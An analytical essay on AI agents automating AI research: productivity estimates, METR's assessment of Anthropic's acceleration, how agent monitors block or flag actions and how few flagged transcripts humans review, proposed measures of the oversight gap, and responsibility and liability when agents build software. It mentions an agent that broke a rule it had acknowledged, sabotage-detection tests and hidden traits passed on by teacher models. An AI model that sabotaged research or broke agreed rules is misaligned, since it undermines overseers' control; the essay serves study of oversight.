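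(useful code)<sup>0.4</sup> × (everything else)<sup>0.6</sup>.

Eight times as much useful code then multiplies output by 8<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 2.3. But if the average line is only a quarter as useful as before, the amount of useful code only doubles, and output is multiplied by 1.3. Redwood Research has guessed elsewhere that having AI write 90% of the code makes engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code with very little value.

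### Why 90% automated is not ten times as fast

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of people's time, and agents take over the tasks that used to fill 90 of them. Even if the agents need no time, ten hours of work remain, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same limit: 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The speed-up reaches that ceiling only if people spend no time briefing the agents or checking their work. If briefing and checking take 15 hours, people work 25 hours in total, and the speed-up is four. The ceiling is also lower if "90%" refers to tasks instead of hours and the remaining tasks are the slow ones. If those tasks took 40 of the original 100 hours, the speed-up can't exceed 2.5, even with no checking.

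Researchers must also wait for experiments to run, and there are only so many chips. Greenblatt estimates that research progress is proportional to

*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *E*<sup>0.45</sup>,

where *L* is how fast people work and *E* is the computing available for experiments. If people work four times as fast with the same computing, research goes 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.14, times as fast. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research of this kind and the rest to larger training runs, so AI progress as a whole speeds up by

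(2/3) × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76.

In this example, automating 90% of the work makes AI progress 1.76 times as fast. Even if people really worked ten times as fast, AI progress would be only 2.7 times as fast. Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement, and he considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, making labour four times as fast makes AI progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast.

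In this example, briefing and checking take up 15 of the 25 hours that people still work, so the easiest way for a company to go faster is to do less of both.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR measured the pace of progress more directly in an assessment it published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

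METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz notes that recent models Anthropic has not released raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

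When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. An index like this estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models tested on it, so adding other companies' models can shift the scale for Anthropic's. Suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19. With a ratio of 1.4, the earlier rise would be nearly 14 points a year, or the current one only 14.

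METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress. Which explanation is right affects whether Anthropic has sped up by 40% or nearly doubled its pace.

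Faster progress also doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress on its index had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around when developers began producing reasoning models and relying more on reinforcement learning. People can evidently nearly double the rate of progress by finding a better way to train models.

The benchmarks also cover only part of the job. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its index. Long tasks are also difficult to measure. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which Anthropic notes was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant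 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Some developers have begun to publish pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on tasks. It is the error a model makes when it predicts text in the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's figures in November, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's in December. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. It also can't show whether people or AI found the improvements.

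### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

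Experiments also need computing power, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's figure for AI's contribution includes some acceleration that came from computing power. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them on. Once he includes the growth in computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

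Under Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli also uses, people would have to work 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress if they had no extra computing for experiments. If that computing also doubled, they would have to work only three times as fast.

Part of the disagreement is about how to divide credit between AI and the computing power it works with. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, it would have had much less reason to buy them without AI, so AI arguably deserves some credit for what the extra computing achieved. But the lower figure is the right one for estimating how much faster AI alone would have made the company.

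Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed that the redactions affected the evidence behind them. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

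The assessment nevertheless changed some minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

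### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

AI that speeds up research will produce better AI, which may speed up research again. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions this process would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. They measure progress in algorithms by how much computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. For a model as good as 2019's GPT-2, that amount has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year.

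Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable models, which can help find it. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. Let *a* be the direct percentage change in the rate at which researchers make further improvements, and let *b* be the percentage change in the models' capability. Let *c* be the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

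*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If *a* were 0.4, the path through more capable models would have to contribute more than 0.6. A shortage of chips or of people with good judgement would make *c* smaller, since a more capable model can't do much to speed up research held up by either shortage.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available data that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual gain has been about 9% per point. So in September 2026 the process did not appear to be self-sustaining, although the gain per point had been rising and they don't rule out that the process will soon sustain itself. The 9% figure relies on reports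 of how much AI helps engineers, so it has the same problems as the surveys. If engineers' true gain is half what they report, the process is much further from sustaining itself than the 9% figure implies.

### What reaches a human reviewer

These estimates don't measure how closely people watch the work that AI does. Anthropic's September figures, as IT之家 reports them, give some idea. One monitoring system checks what an agent is about to do and can block or change it. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about 0.002%, or one in 47,000, which comes to more than 20,000 blocked actions.

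A second system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review the roughly 50 with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 people working full time.

When engineers at Anthropic read results or approve changes, they also see some of what their own agents did. The review of the 50 transcripts is the part of the human checking that doesn't depend on the person who delegated the task noticing a problem.

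The low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, or that the monitor often misses dangerous actions. Anthropic could find out which by planting some dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

### Measuring the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of that kind as one of 14 measures for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has.

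| Kind of measure | What a company would record |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare on the same tasks; whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research; AI's tendency to deceive or cheat; how much less computing a given score requires each year |
| Surveys | How much staff think AI helps them; how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions |
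| Records of work | How researchers spend their time; how much AI-produced work proves defective, sorted by how closely people checked it; attempts by AI to subvert real research |
| Company data | The number of researchers and their performance; how the company divides its computing; computing as a share of research spending; what AI may do without a person's approval |

By their definition, a person oversees AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more experiments and code to review while leaving fewer people who work closely enough with the systems to spot a mistake. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs, a company can monitor them constantly, which staff would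 never accept, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. However, a company may use that time to make its models more capable instead.

Defect records would provide the best evidence that people had stopped checking effectively. Suppose 2% of the AI-written changes that people read closely are faulty, compared with 6% of those nobody reads. If the unread share grows from 10% to 60%, the overall fault rate rises from 2.4% to 4.4%, even though the model is no worse. In practice, engineers would probably read the riskiest changes first, so the company should also have people closely check a random sample. Otherwise the unread changes could look safe only because they were simple.

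Time records and lists of permissions would reveal a problem before the defects come to light. One warning sign would be review hours that stay flat while agents' output rises. A growing list of things that agents may do without approval would show where the company had decided not to check at all. The survey of high-stakes decisions matters because Claude can shape decisions that managers still make. If they choose the next training run from a shortlist that Claude drew up, Claude has decided which options they will consider.

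None of the 14 measures directly tests whether people understand the work. Hours spent reviewing are a poor substitute, because an engineer can spend an hour on Claude's account of an experiment and learn only what Claude put in it. A company could test understanding by picking approved changes at random and asking whoever approved them to explain what each one does and predict what would happen without it. If fewer people could answer each year, the company would know that its staff were increasingly approving work they didn't understand, even if the code was still good.

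## Whether responsibility weakens when people delegate the building

People often have to answer for work they don't fully understand, as the head of a hospital does for operations she could never perform. Some philosophers think this stops being fair when a machine does the work in a way nobody chose or could have predicted. If they are right, the two claims in the tool description fail together, because people who do less of the building also have less to answer for.

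### How a gap could arise

The argument began with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied it to weapons. Applied to building AI, it has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. People who leave the method and the checking to AI agents lose some of that control and foresight, and may lose too much.
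3. It makes no sense to blame the agents.
4. So for some harms, there will be nobody it is fair to blame.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, which come with a manual. An operator who follows the manual is in control and responsible for the result. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, people who burn their house down with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

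A manufacturer can't state in a manual what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will perform well in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this delay. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust.

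Matthias also foresaw part of what has happened to programmers. When they wrote every statement themselves, every error was theirs. Someone who trains a neural network chooses its structure but can't read off what it has learned. In genetic programming, where programs evolve through variation and selection, machine-written code comes between the programmer and the product. He calls the programmer at that stage a "creator of software organisms".

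Agents that write training code add a similar layer, but Matthias was concerned with code that its creator cannot check. Engineers can still read their agents' code, so companies have chosen to give up this control. His argument therefore applies less strongly to code than to hidden traits that a model picks up from harmless-looking data.

Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. But Sparrow thinks an aircraft that really chooses its own targets is different. The officer's orders influence its choice without determining it, so blaming the officer becomes less fair as the aircraft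 chooses more freely.

Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons. Few people would apply that rule outside war. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. Even if AI development produces responsibility gaps, we would need a further argument to show that companies should stop delegating.

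### Control over a risk

Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that the officer has it. In Himmelreich's definition, people control an outcome if some order they could give would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it wouldn't happen without that order. An officer who tells an aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets doesn't control which target it hits, because the aircraft would have picked another in slightly different conditions. But no bombs fall unless the officer gives the order, so the officer controls whether anyone faces the risk.

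He compares this with a killer who has two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer didn't control which captive died, but that is no excuse.

The same reasoning applies to a manager who delegates to agents. Suppose they make 500 changes to a training pipeline, and each change independently has a 1 in 500 chance of introducing a harmful fault that nobody catches. No one can say which change will be faulty, but the chance of at least one such fault is

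1 − (499/500)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 63%.

The manager has no control over which fault occurs, but she does control whether to take a 63% risk of one.

Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote, where he says that statistics about how well lifts perform can't settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that any particular lift will work. That is a reasonable answer when the question is who to blame for one executive's missed meeting, but it doesn't help much in identifying who decided to expose office workers to such delays.

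Himmelreich concedes that, on his view, the officer is responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly, for the bombing that resulted. Philosophers who want to hold the officer responsible for the bombing too can trace the loss of control back to an earlier choice, as we do with drunk drivers who can't brake in time but chose to drink. Either way, people control the choice to delegate.

Someone can be responsible for a risk without deserving blame. Himmelreich describes a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, although everyone knows it is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The commander has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but may have done nothing wrong. Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders who had a real choice about whether to deploy the machine. An executive who decides the company will use agents has that choice, but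 a junior engineer who has to use them may not.

### What reasonable care requires

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) argues that a machine's autonomy can't excuse carelessness, just as it can't excuse malice. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to find out what might go wrong, and it injures some bystanders. She couldn't have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is still to blame because she should have looked for the risks and reduced them. So a responsibility gap can arise only if everyone took reasonable care, and Königs thinks those who believe in such gaps haven't made clear when that happens.

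He also doubts that any remaining gaps would matter much. He thinks it is always fair to blame the careless, so he does not share the fear that developers will become careless if it is unfair to blame them. Victims might deserve compensation even when nobody is to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any gaps, because either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is keeping the risk morally acceptable.

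Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies to Königs that it makes no sense to call something a gap if it need not trouble anyone. The dispute is partly about a word, since Königs could speak of an absence of blame instead. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some gaps, because people sometimes face choices in which every option is bad and somebody has to carry the guilt. His argument may support letting a machine choose between two patients, but it hardly justifies letting one choose training data unsupervised.

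A more serious difficulty for Königs is how to decide what counts as reasonable care. If every AI company stops reading most of its agents' code, a company that reads one change in fifty will look careful by comparison. If we measure care by what competitors do, the standard falls as delegation spreads, and more harms become nobody's fault. To avoid this, we have to base the standard on how serious the harm could be and how much checking would cost.

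Someone could also agree to take the blame in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever autonomous machines do. This would ease Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the person would have consented. But Kiener (2022) asks whether people can close a responsibility gap at will. An executive can promise to explain what happened and to pay for the damage, but it is harder to see how promising to be guilty could make her so.

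### Whether an agent could take the blame

Sparrow considers ways to punish a machine, such as docking its wages, restricting its movements or destroying it. He thinks none of them would count as punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

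Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets different conditions for responsibility. To be responsible, something must be able to judge right from wrong and act on its judgement, have the information it needs to do so, and control its choices. List thinks some companies meet these conditions, since they have procedures for judging what is permissible and can give reasons for what they do. Companies can't suffer, so if he is right, the ability to suffer isn't necessary for responsibility and Sparrow's reason for excusing machines fails.

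List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet his conditions, though he thought none did in 2021. Agents can now discuss rules and reasons fluently, but they don't reliably act on them. In PostTrainBench, for example, an agent broke a rule it had acknowledged. The third step of the argument therefore seems to hold for now, though List gives better reasons for it than Sparrow does.

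### Many hands

Königs's example of an engineer who builds and operates the vehicle alone leaves out a problem much older than learning machines. In an organisation, a harm can result from many people's small contributions, none of which seems enough to deserve much blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software, including the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses. The machine's software, its missing safety hardware and the handling of early complaints all contributed. She thought this combination of causes made it hard to hold anyone to account, but she did not conclude that nobody deserved to be.

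Mark Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) points out that AI adds "many things" to the problem of many hands. But agents can reduce the number of people involved. If one manager with a group of agents replaces a department of twenty, an investigator has fewer people to question and a more complete record of what happened, and the manager can't blame her colleagues, though she may blame the agents.

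Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when many people contribute to a harm, there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to shrug this off as bad luck. He owes the parents an explanation, even if all he can say is that he did his best. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, whether or not they were at fault.

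The same holds when several people contribute. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software tells a car to speed up when the road looks clear, but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog and skids, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan must each answer for the crash, and the other's involvement does not reduce what either has to answer for.

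If fifty people each had a small part in a harm, then on Kiener's view the victim can question all of them, but may struggle to get more than an apology from each. List suggests a better target, the organisation itself. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, with the loss of almost two hundred lives. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List thinks much of the remaining responsibility belonged to the company, because its procedures were at fault.

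List still holds individuals responsible for a group's actions if they knowingly carried them out, authorised them, or designed the organisation that produced them. He assigns responsibility for an AI system's actions in the same way. At an AI company, the person who decides how many changes a reviewer must approve each day can cause more faults by that decision than the reviewer does by any single approval.

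### The person nearest the machine

The opposite injustice is to blame someone who had almost no control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. In her cases, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a light showed that a valve had received the signal to close but not whether it had closed. Operators misread the situation, and much of the early blame fell on them.

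Elish describes where blame tends to fall without arguing that it belongs there. In AI development, an investigation can easily consider only the person who signed the approval. Sparrow raises a related doubt about human oversight. If a computer marks an object on a pilot's screen as hostile and the pilot fires, the pilot has made the final decision, but he relied on a judgement he had no time to check. An engineer who approves data because a model rated it highly is in a similar position.

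### Four kinds of responsibility

Much of the debate so far concerns blame. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, partly because responsibility is a flexible practice that includes more than blame. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the disagreement to older disputes about what responsibility is, particularly how much it depends on reactions such as resentment.

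*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. The last column of the table applies them to AI development.

| Kind | What it involves | What delegation can change |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, because of what one intended, knew or controlled | People foresee less, so more of them have a plausible excuse |
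| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | An engineer can't explain a choice that an agent made and she never looked at |
| Public accountability | A public body explaining its actions to a public forum | An agency that uses the model may depend on a private developer for the explanation |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared values | Staff may assume that a monitor or a model judge is looking for problems |

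Delegation probably does the most damage to moral accountability. A manager can be to blame for failing to check, but she can't explain reasoning she never followed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry particularly about engineers who no longer discuss with one another what they are building and why. The decline of office hours at OpenAI left fewer occasions for such conversations.

Agents' logs can show what the agents did, but not why a manager thought it acceptable to leave the choice to an agent. Only the manager can explain that, and only if she thought about it.

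The duty to prevent harm doesn't shrink when people delegate, but it becomes easier to neglect. In a team of people, somebody may notice a problem that isn't their job and raise it. If agents do most of the work, the company has to assign the job of noticing and raising such problems.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise attempts to close all these gaps with a single technical or legal fix. A more explainable model would help a doctor justify a diagnosis but wouldn't make the developers care about patients. A rule that made the company pay for all damage would compensate a patient, but she might still not learn what had gone wrong.

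### A faulty filter

An invented case shows how someone can have one of these kinds of responsibility without another. A manager at an AI company asks a group of agents to improve a model's post-training so that the model gives better health advice. She sets a deadline, a budget and a target score on a benchmark. The agents use a teacher model licensed from another developer to write 200,000 answers to medical questions.

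One agent writes a filter to remove repetitive text, so that the student model won't learn to recite stock phrases. About 10,000 of the answers warn against combining certain medicines, and most use nearly the same wording. The filter treats this wording as repetition and deletes 9,000 of the warnings, along with 21,000 answers that really are repetitive.

A model judge scores a random sample of 1,000 answers from the remaining 170,000 and rates 98% of the sample accurate. A junior engineer reads the judge's summary and approves the data. She handles about 60 such requests a day, which leaves eight minutes for each. After training, the model reaches its target score on a benchmark that includes few questions about combining medicines, and an executive approves the release.

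A few weeks later, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the model what to take for a sore knee. It recommends ibuprofen and doesn't mention that the two together can cause serious bleeding. He takes it and ends up in hospital.

The judge missed the fault because it checked only the answers the filter had kept, and the problem was with the ones it had deleted. Counting the warnings in a sample of 1,000 kept answers would have revealed the fault, since about six would have contained one, compared with 50 before filtering. Checking the deleted answers would have been even easier. Because 30% of them contained warnings, someone who read 20 at random would have had a less than one in a thousand chance (0.7<sup>20</sup>) of seeing none.

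| | Could they have known? | Could they have stopped it? | What did they gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes, by asking someone to read a few deleted answers | Yes | A better score by the deadline |
| Junior engineer | Hardly, from a summary that left out the deletions | Yes, but she had no reason to | Nothing beyond her salary |
| Designer of the approval process | Yes, since filters often delete too much | Yes, by showing reviewers the deletions | Faster approvals |
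| Executive | Not about the filter, but the danger of bad medical advice was obvious | Yes, by requiring tests on combinations of medicines | Earlier revenue for the company |
| Teacher model's developer | No | Only by refusing to license the model | A licence fee |

The agents and the judge had access to the deleted answers, and a better-designed agent might have flagged them. But they gained nothing, and they can't take the blame if the third step of the argument holds.

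If we accept Königs's account, there is no gap in blame here. Reading 20 deleted answers would have taken a few minutes, and the harm at stake was serious, so leaving out that check was careless. How the blame divides between the manager and the designer of the process depends on whose job it was to make sure someone read them. The executive shares the blame if the company released a health model without testing for one of the best-known dangers of medical advice.

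On the stricter view of ignorance, though, the manager is to blame only if she knew at some point that it was wrong not to check. If that never occurred to her or the others, perhaps nobody is to blame, even though the check was easy. This gap in responsibility would be the same if a human programmer had written the filter, because it comes from a theory about ignorance.

The junior engineer is most at risk of unfair blame, because her name is on the approval. Kiener would still expect her to answer for her part, since she contributed to the harm and her job was to guard against bad data. Her answer could be short, and it would identify the people who gave her eight minutes and an incomplete summary. The teacher model's developer probably has no such duty, because it had no control over how its customer would filter the data.

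In List's terms, the manager carried out the project, the executive authorised the release, and the designer shaped the procedure. The company as a whole is also responsible, because it set the number of approvals and took most of the profit. That makes it the obvious party to compensate the man, whatever a court would decide. It can also give him a full explanation, because it has the filter's code and a record of what the filter deleted.

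Suppose instead that the filter worked, and the model's habit of leaving out warnings came from a hidden trait in the teacher. The company read samples of the data before and after filtering. It also tested the model on hundreds of combinations of medicines, but the habit appeared only with an unusual phrasing that nobody tried. This case is much closer to a real responsibility gap. If the company took all the care the danger called for, Königs would say nobody is to blame.

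Even then, the company knew that teachers can pass on traits no one can see in the data, and decided to use one anyway. In Himmelreich's terms, it is responsible for taking that risk, and it should be able to tell the man why the risk seemed worth taking. He might reasonably find the explanation inadequate, especially if the main reason was to save money. The company would then have been wrong to use the teacher at all, and would be to blame.

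### More than a tool, less than a person

Sparrow thinks advanced weapons will fall between tools and responsible persons, and he compares them to child soldiers. A child soldier chooses whom to shoot, so his commander doesn't fully control him, but he is too young to bear the blame. Himmelreich uses the term "merely minimal agents" for things that can form beliefs, decide and act but can't be responsible for what they do.

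Even if AI agents are minimal agents, the people who use them aren't necessarily excused. Himmelreich notes that animals are minimal agents too. We still blame an owner who lets a dangerous dog loose, even though the dog chose whom to bite. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also counts against his argument, because we usually blame people more for sending children into battle. He could reply that we blame them for using children at all, not for each killing. But that reply would apply to AI only if using agents for the task were also wrong.

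List finds the category useful for showing where society needs protection. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible, or if a person or company formally takes on full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that an agreement to take on responsibility can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. If that is right, filling the gap depends mainly on the company's own responsibility, whatever the AI's status.

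Others suspect that the category is mainly an excuse. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) argues that a machine that really made its own decisions would be a momentous discovery and would place much greater moral demands on us. If machines don't make their own decisions, it concludes, there are "no killer robots, just us". Bryson similarly fears that institutions will blame their machines.

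This leaves out animals, which make choices of a kind without being persons, so something in between is possible. But the suspicion is reasonable when a company calls its agents colleagues while they do well and stresses their independence when something goes wrong. List shares the suspicion and warns that nobody should escape the consequences of a harmful decision because "the algorithm did it".

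If the agent in the filter case were considered more than a tool, the same people could still have prevented the harm, and the manager would have a stronger reason to check the agent's work. She can expect a simple program to do what its code specifies, but an agent that chooses its own method may reach the target in a way she would have rejected if she had seen it.

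## How courts assign liability for what software does

When someone sues over an injury, the court has to decide who pays, whether or not anyone deserves moral blame. The man hospitalized in the faulty-filter case can't sue the agent that wrote the filter, because it owns nothing and isn't a legal person. He needs legal grounds for holding a person or company liable. Several exist, but some work much better than others when AI built the software.

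### Programs as instruments

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American agency law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, defines a legal agent as a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. An AI agent isn't a person, so it can't be a legal agent, however independently it works. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it, even if it goes wrong in a way nobody expected.

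This is very close to the tool description, and it works well for contracts. If a shop's program accepts an order, the shop has accepted it. But it can leave the victim of an accident worse off than if an employee had caused it. Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of her work, however carefully it trained and supervised her. When a program makes the same mistake, there is no careless employee for the company to answer for, so the victim has to show that a person was careless in making or using the program, or that it was a defective product.

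Classifying AI as a tool doesn't guarantee that anyone will be liable for what it does. Suppose a company employs 100 people to clean medical data and replaces 95 of them with agents. If one of those 95 people had carelessly deleted a set of warnings, the company would have been liable. If an agent deletes the same warnings, the victim has to show that one of the five remaining employees, or whoever set up the process, was at fault. That may not be hard, but it is an extra step that the company created by automating.

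### A chatbot's wrong answer

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral. Its reply led him to believe that he could pay full fare and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline accepted such requests only before the flight. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees.

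Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. The law firm Lerners says he had to establish that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement through the chatbot, and that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result. All of these facts concern the airline and its customer. According to another firm, Lenczner Slaght (2024), the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot. The result would presumably have been the same if an AI model had written all of the chatbot's code.

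Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the tribunal's reasoning in the case. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal inferred that the airline was "in effect" calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. People remember the case for that argument, though the airline may never have put it that way. Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers.

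*Moffatt* is a small case, and its reasoning doesn't bind other courts. It also involved only the company that used the chatbot, so anyone suing the software's supplier needs a different argument.

### When the supplier becomes the agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, relying on US employment discrimination laws, which cover "any agent" of an employer.

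Judge Rita Lin let part of the case against Workday proceed in July 2024. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that she held a supplier can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. The possible agent is Workday, and its software remains an instrument, but Lin refused to treat a decision differently because software had made it. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her warning that doing so would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

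The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims alleged disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley therefore needs evidence about who gets rejected and evidence that employers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. He doesn't have to prove what any programmer knew, so it matters little whether people or models wrote the software.

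The judge contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker has no part in that decision. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the difference is how much weight the software's output carries. If recruiters are free to ignore a recommendation but almost never do, the supplier has in practice made the decision. Chang contrasts this with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a journalist asked ChatGPT for information, received false statements about a man named Walters, and recognised within about an hour and a half that they were false. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. On Chang's reading, the journalist had delegated nothing, because he still judged the output himself.

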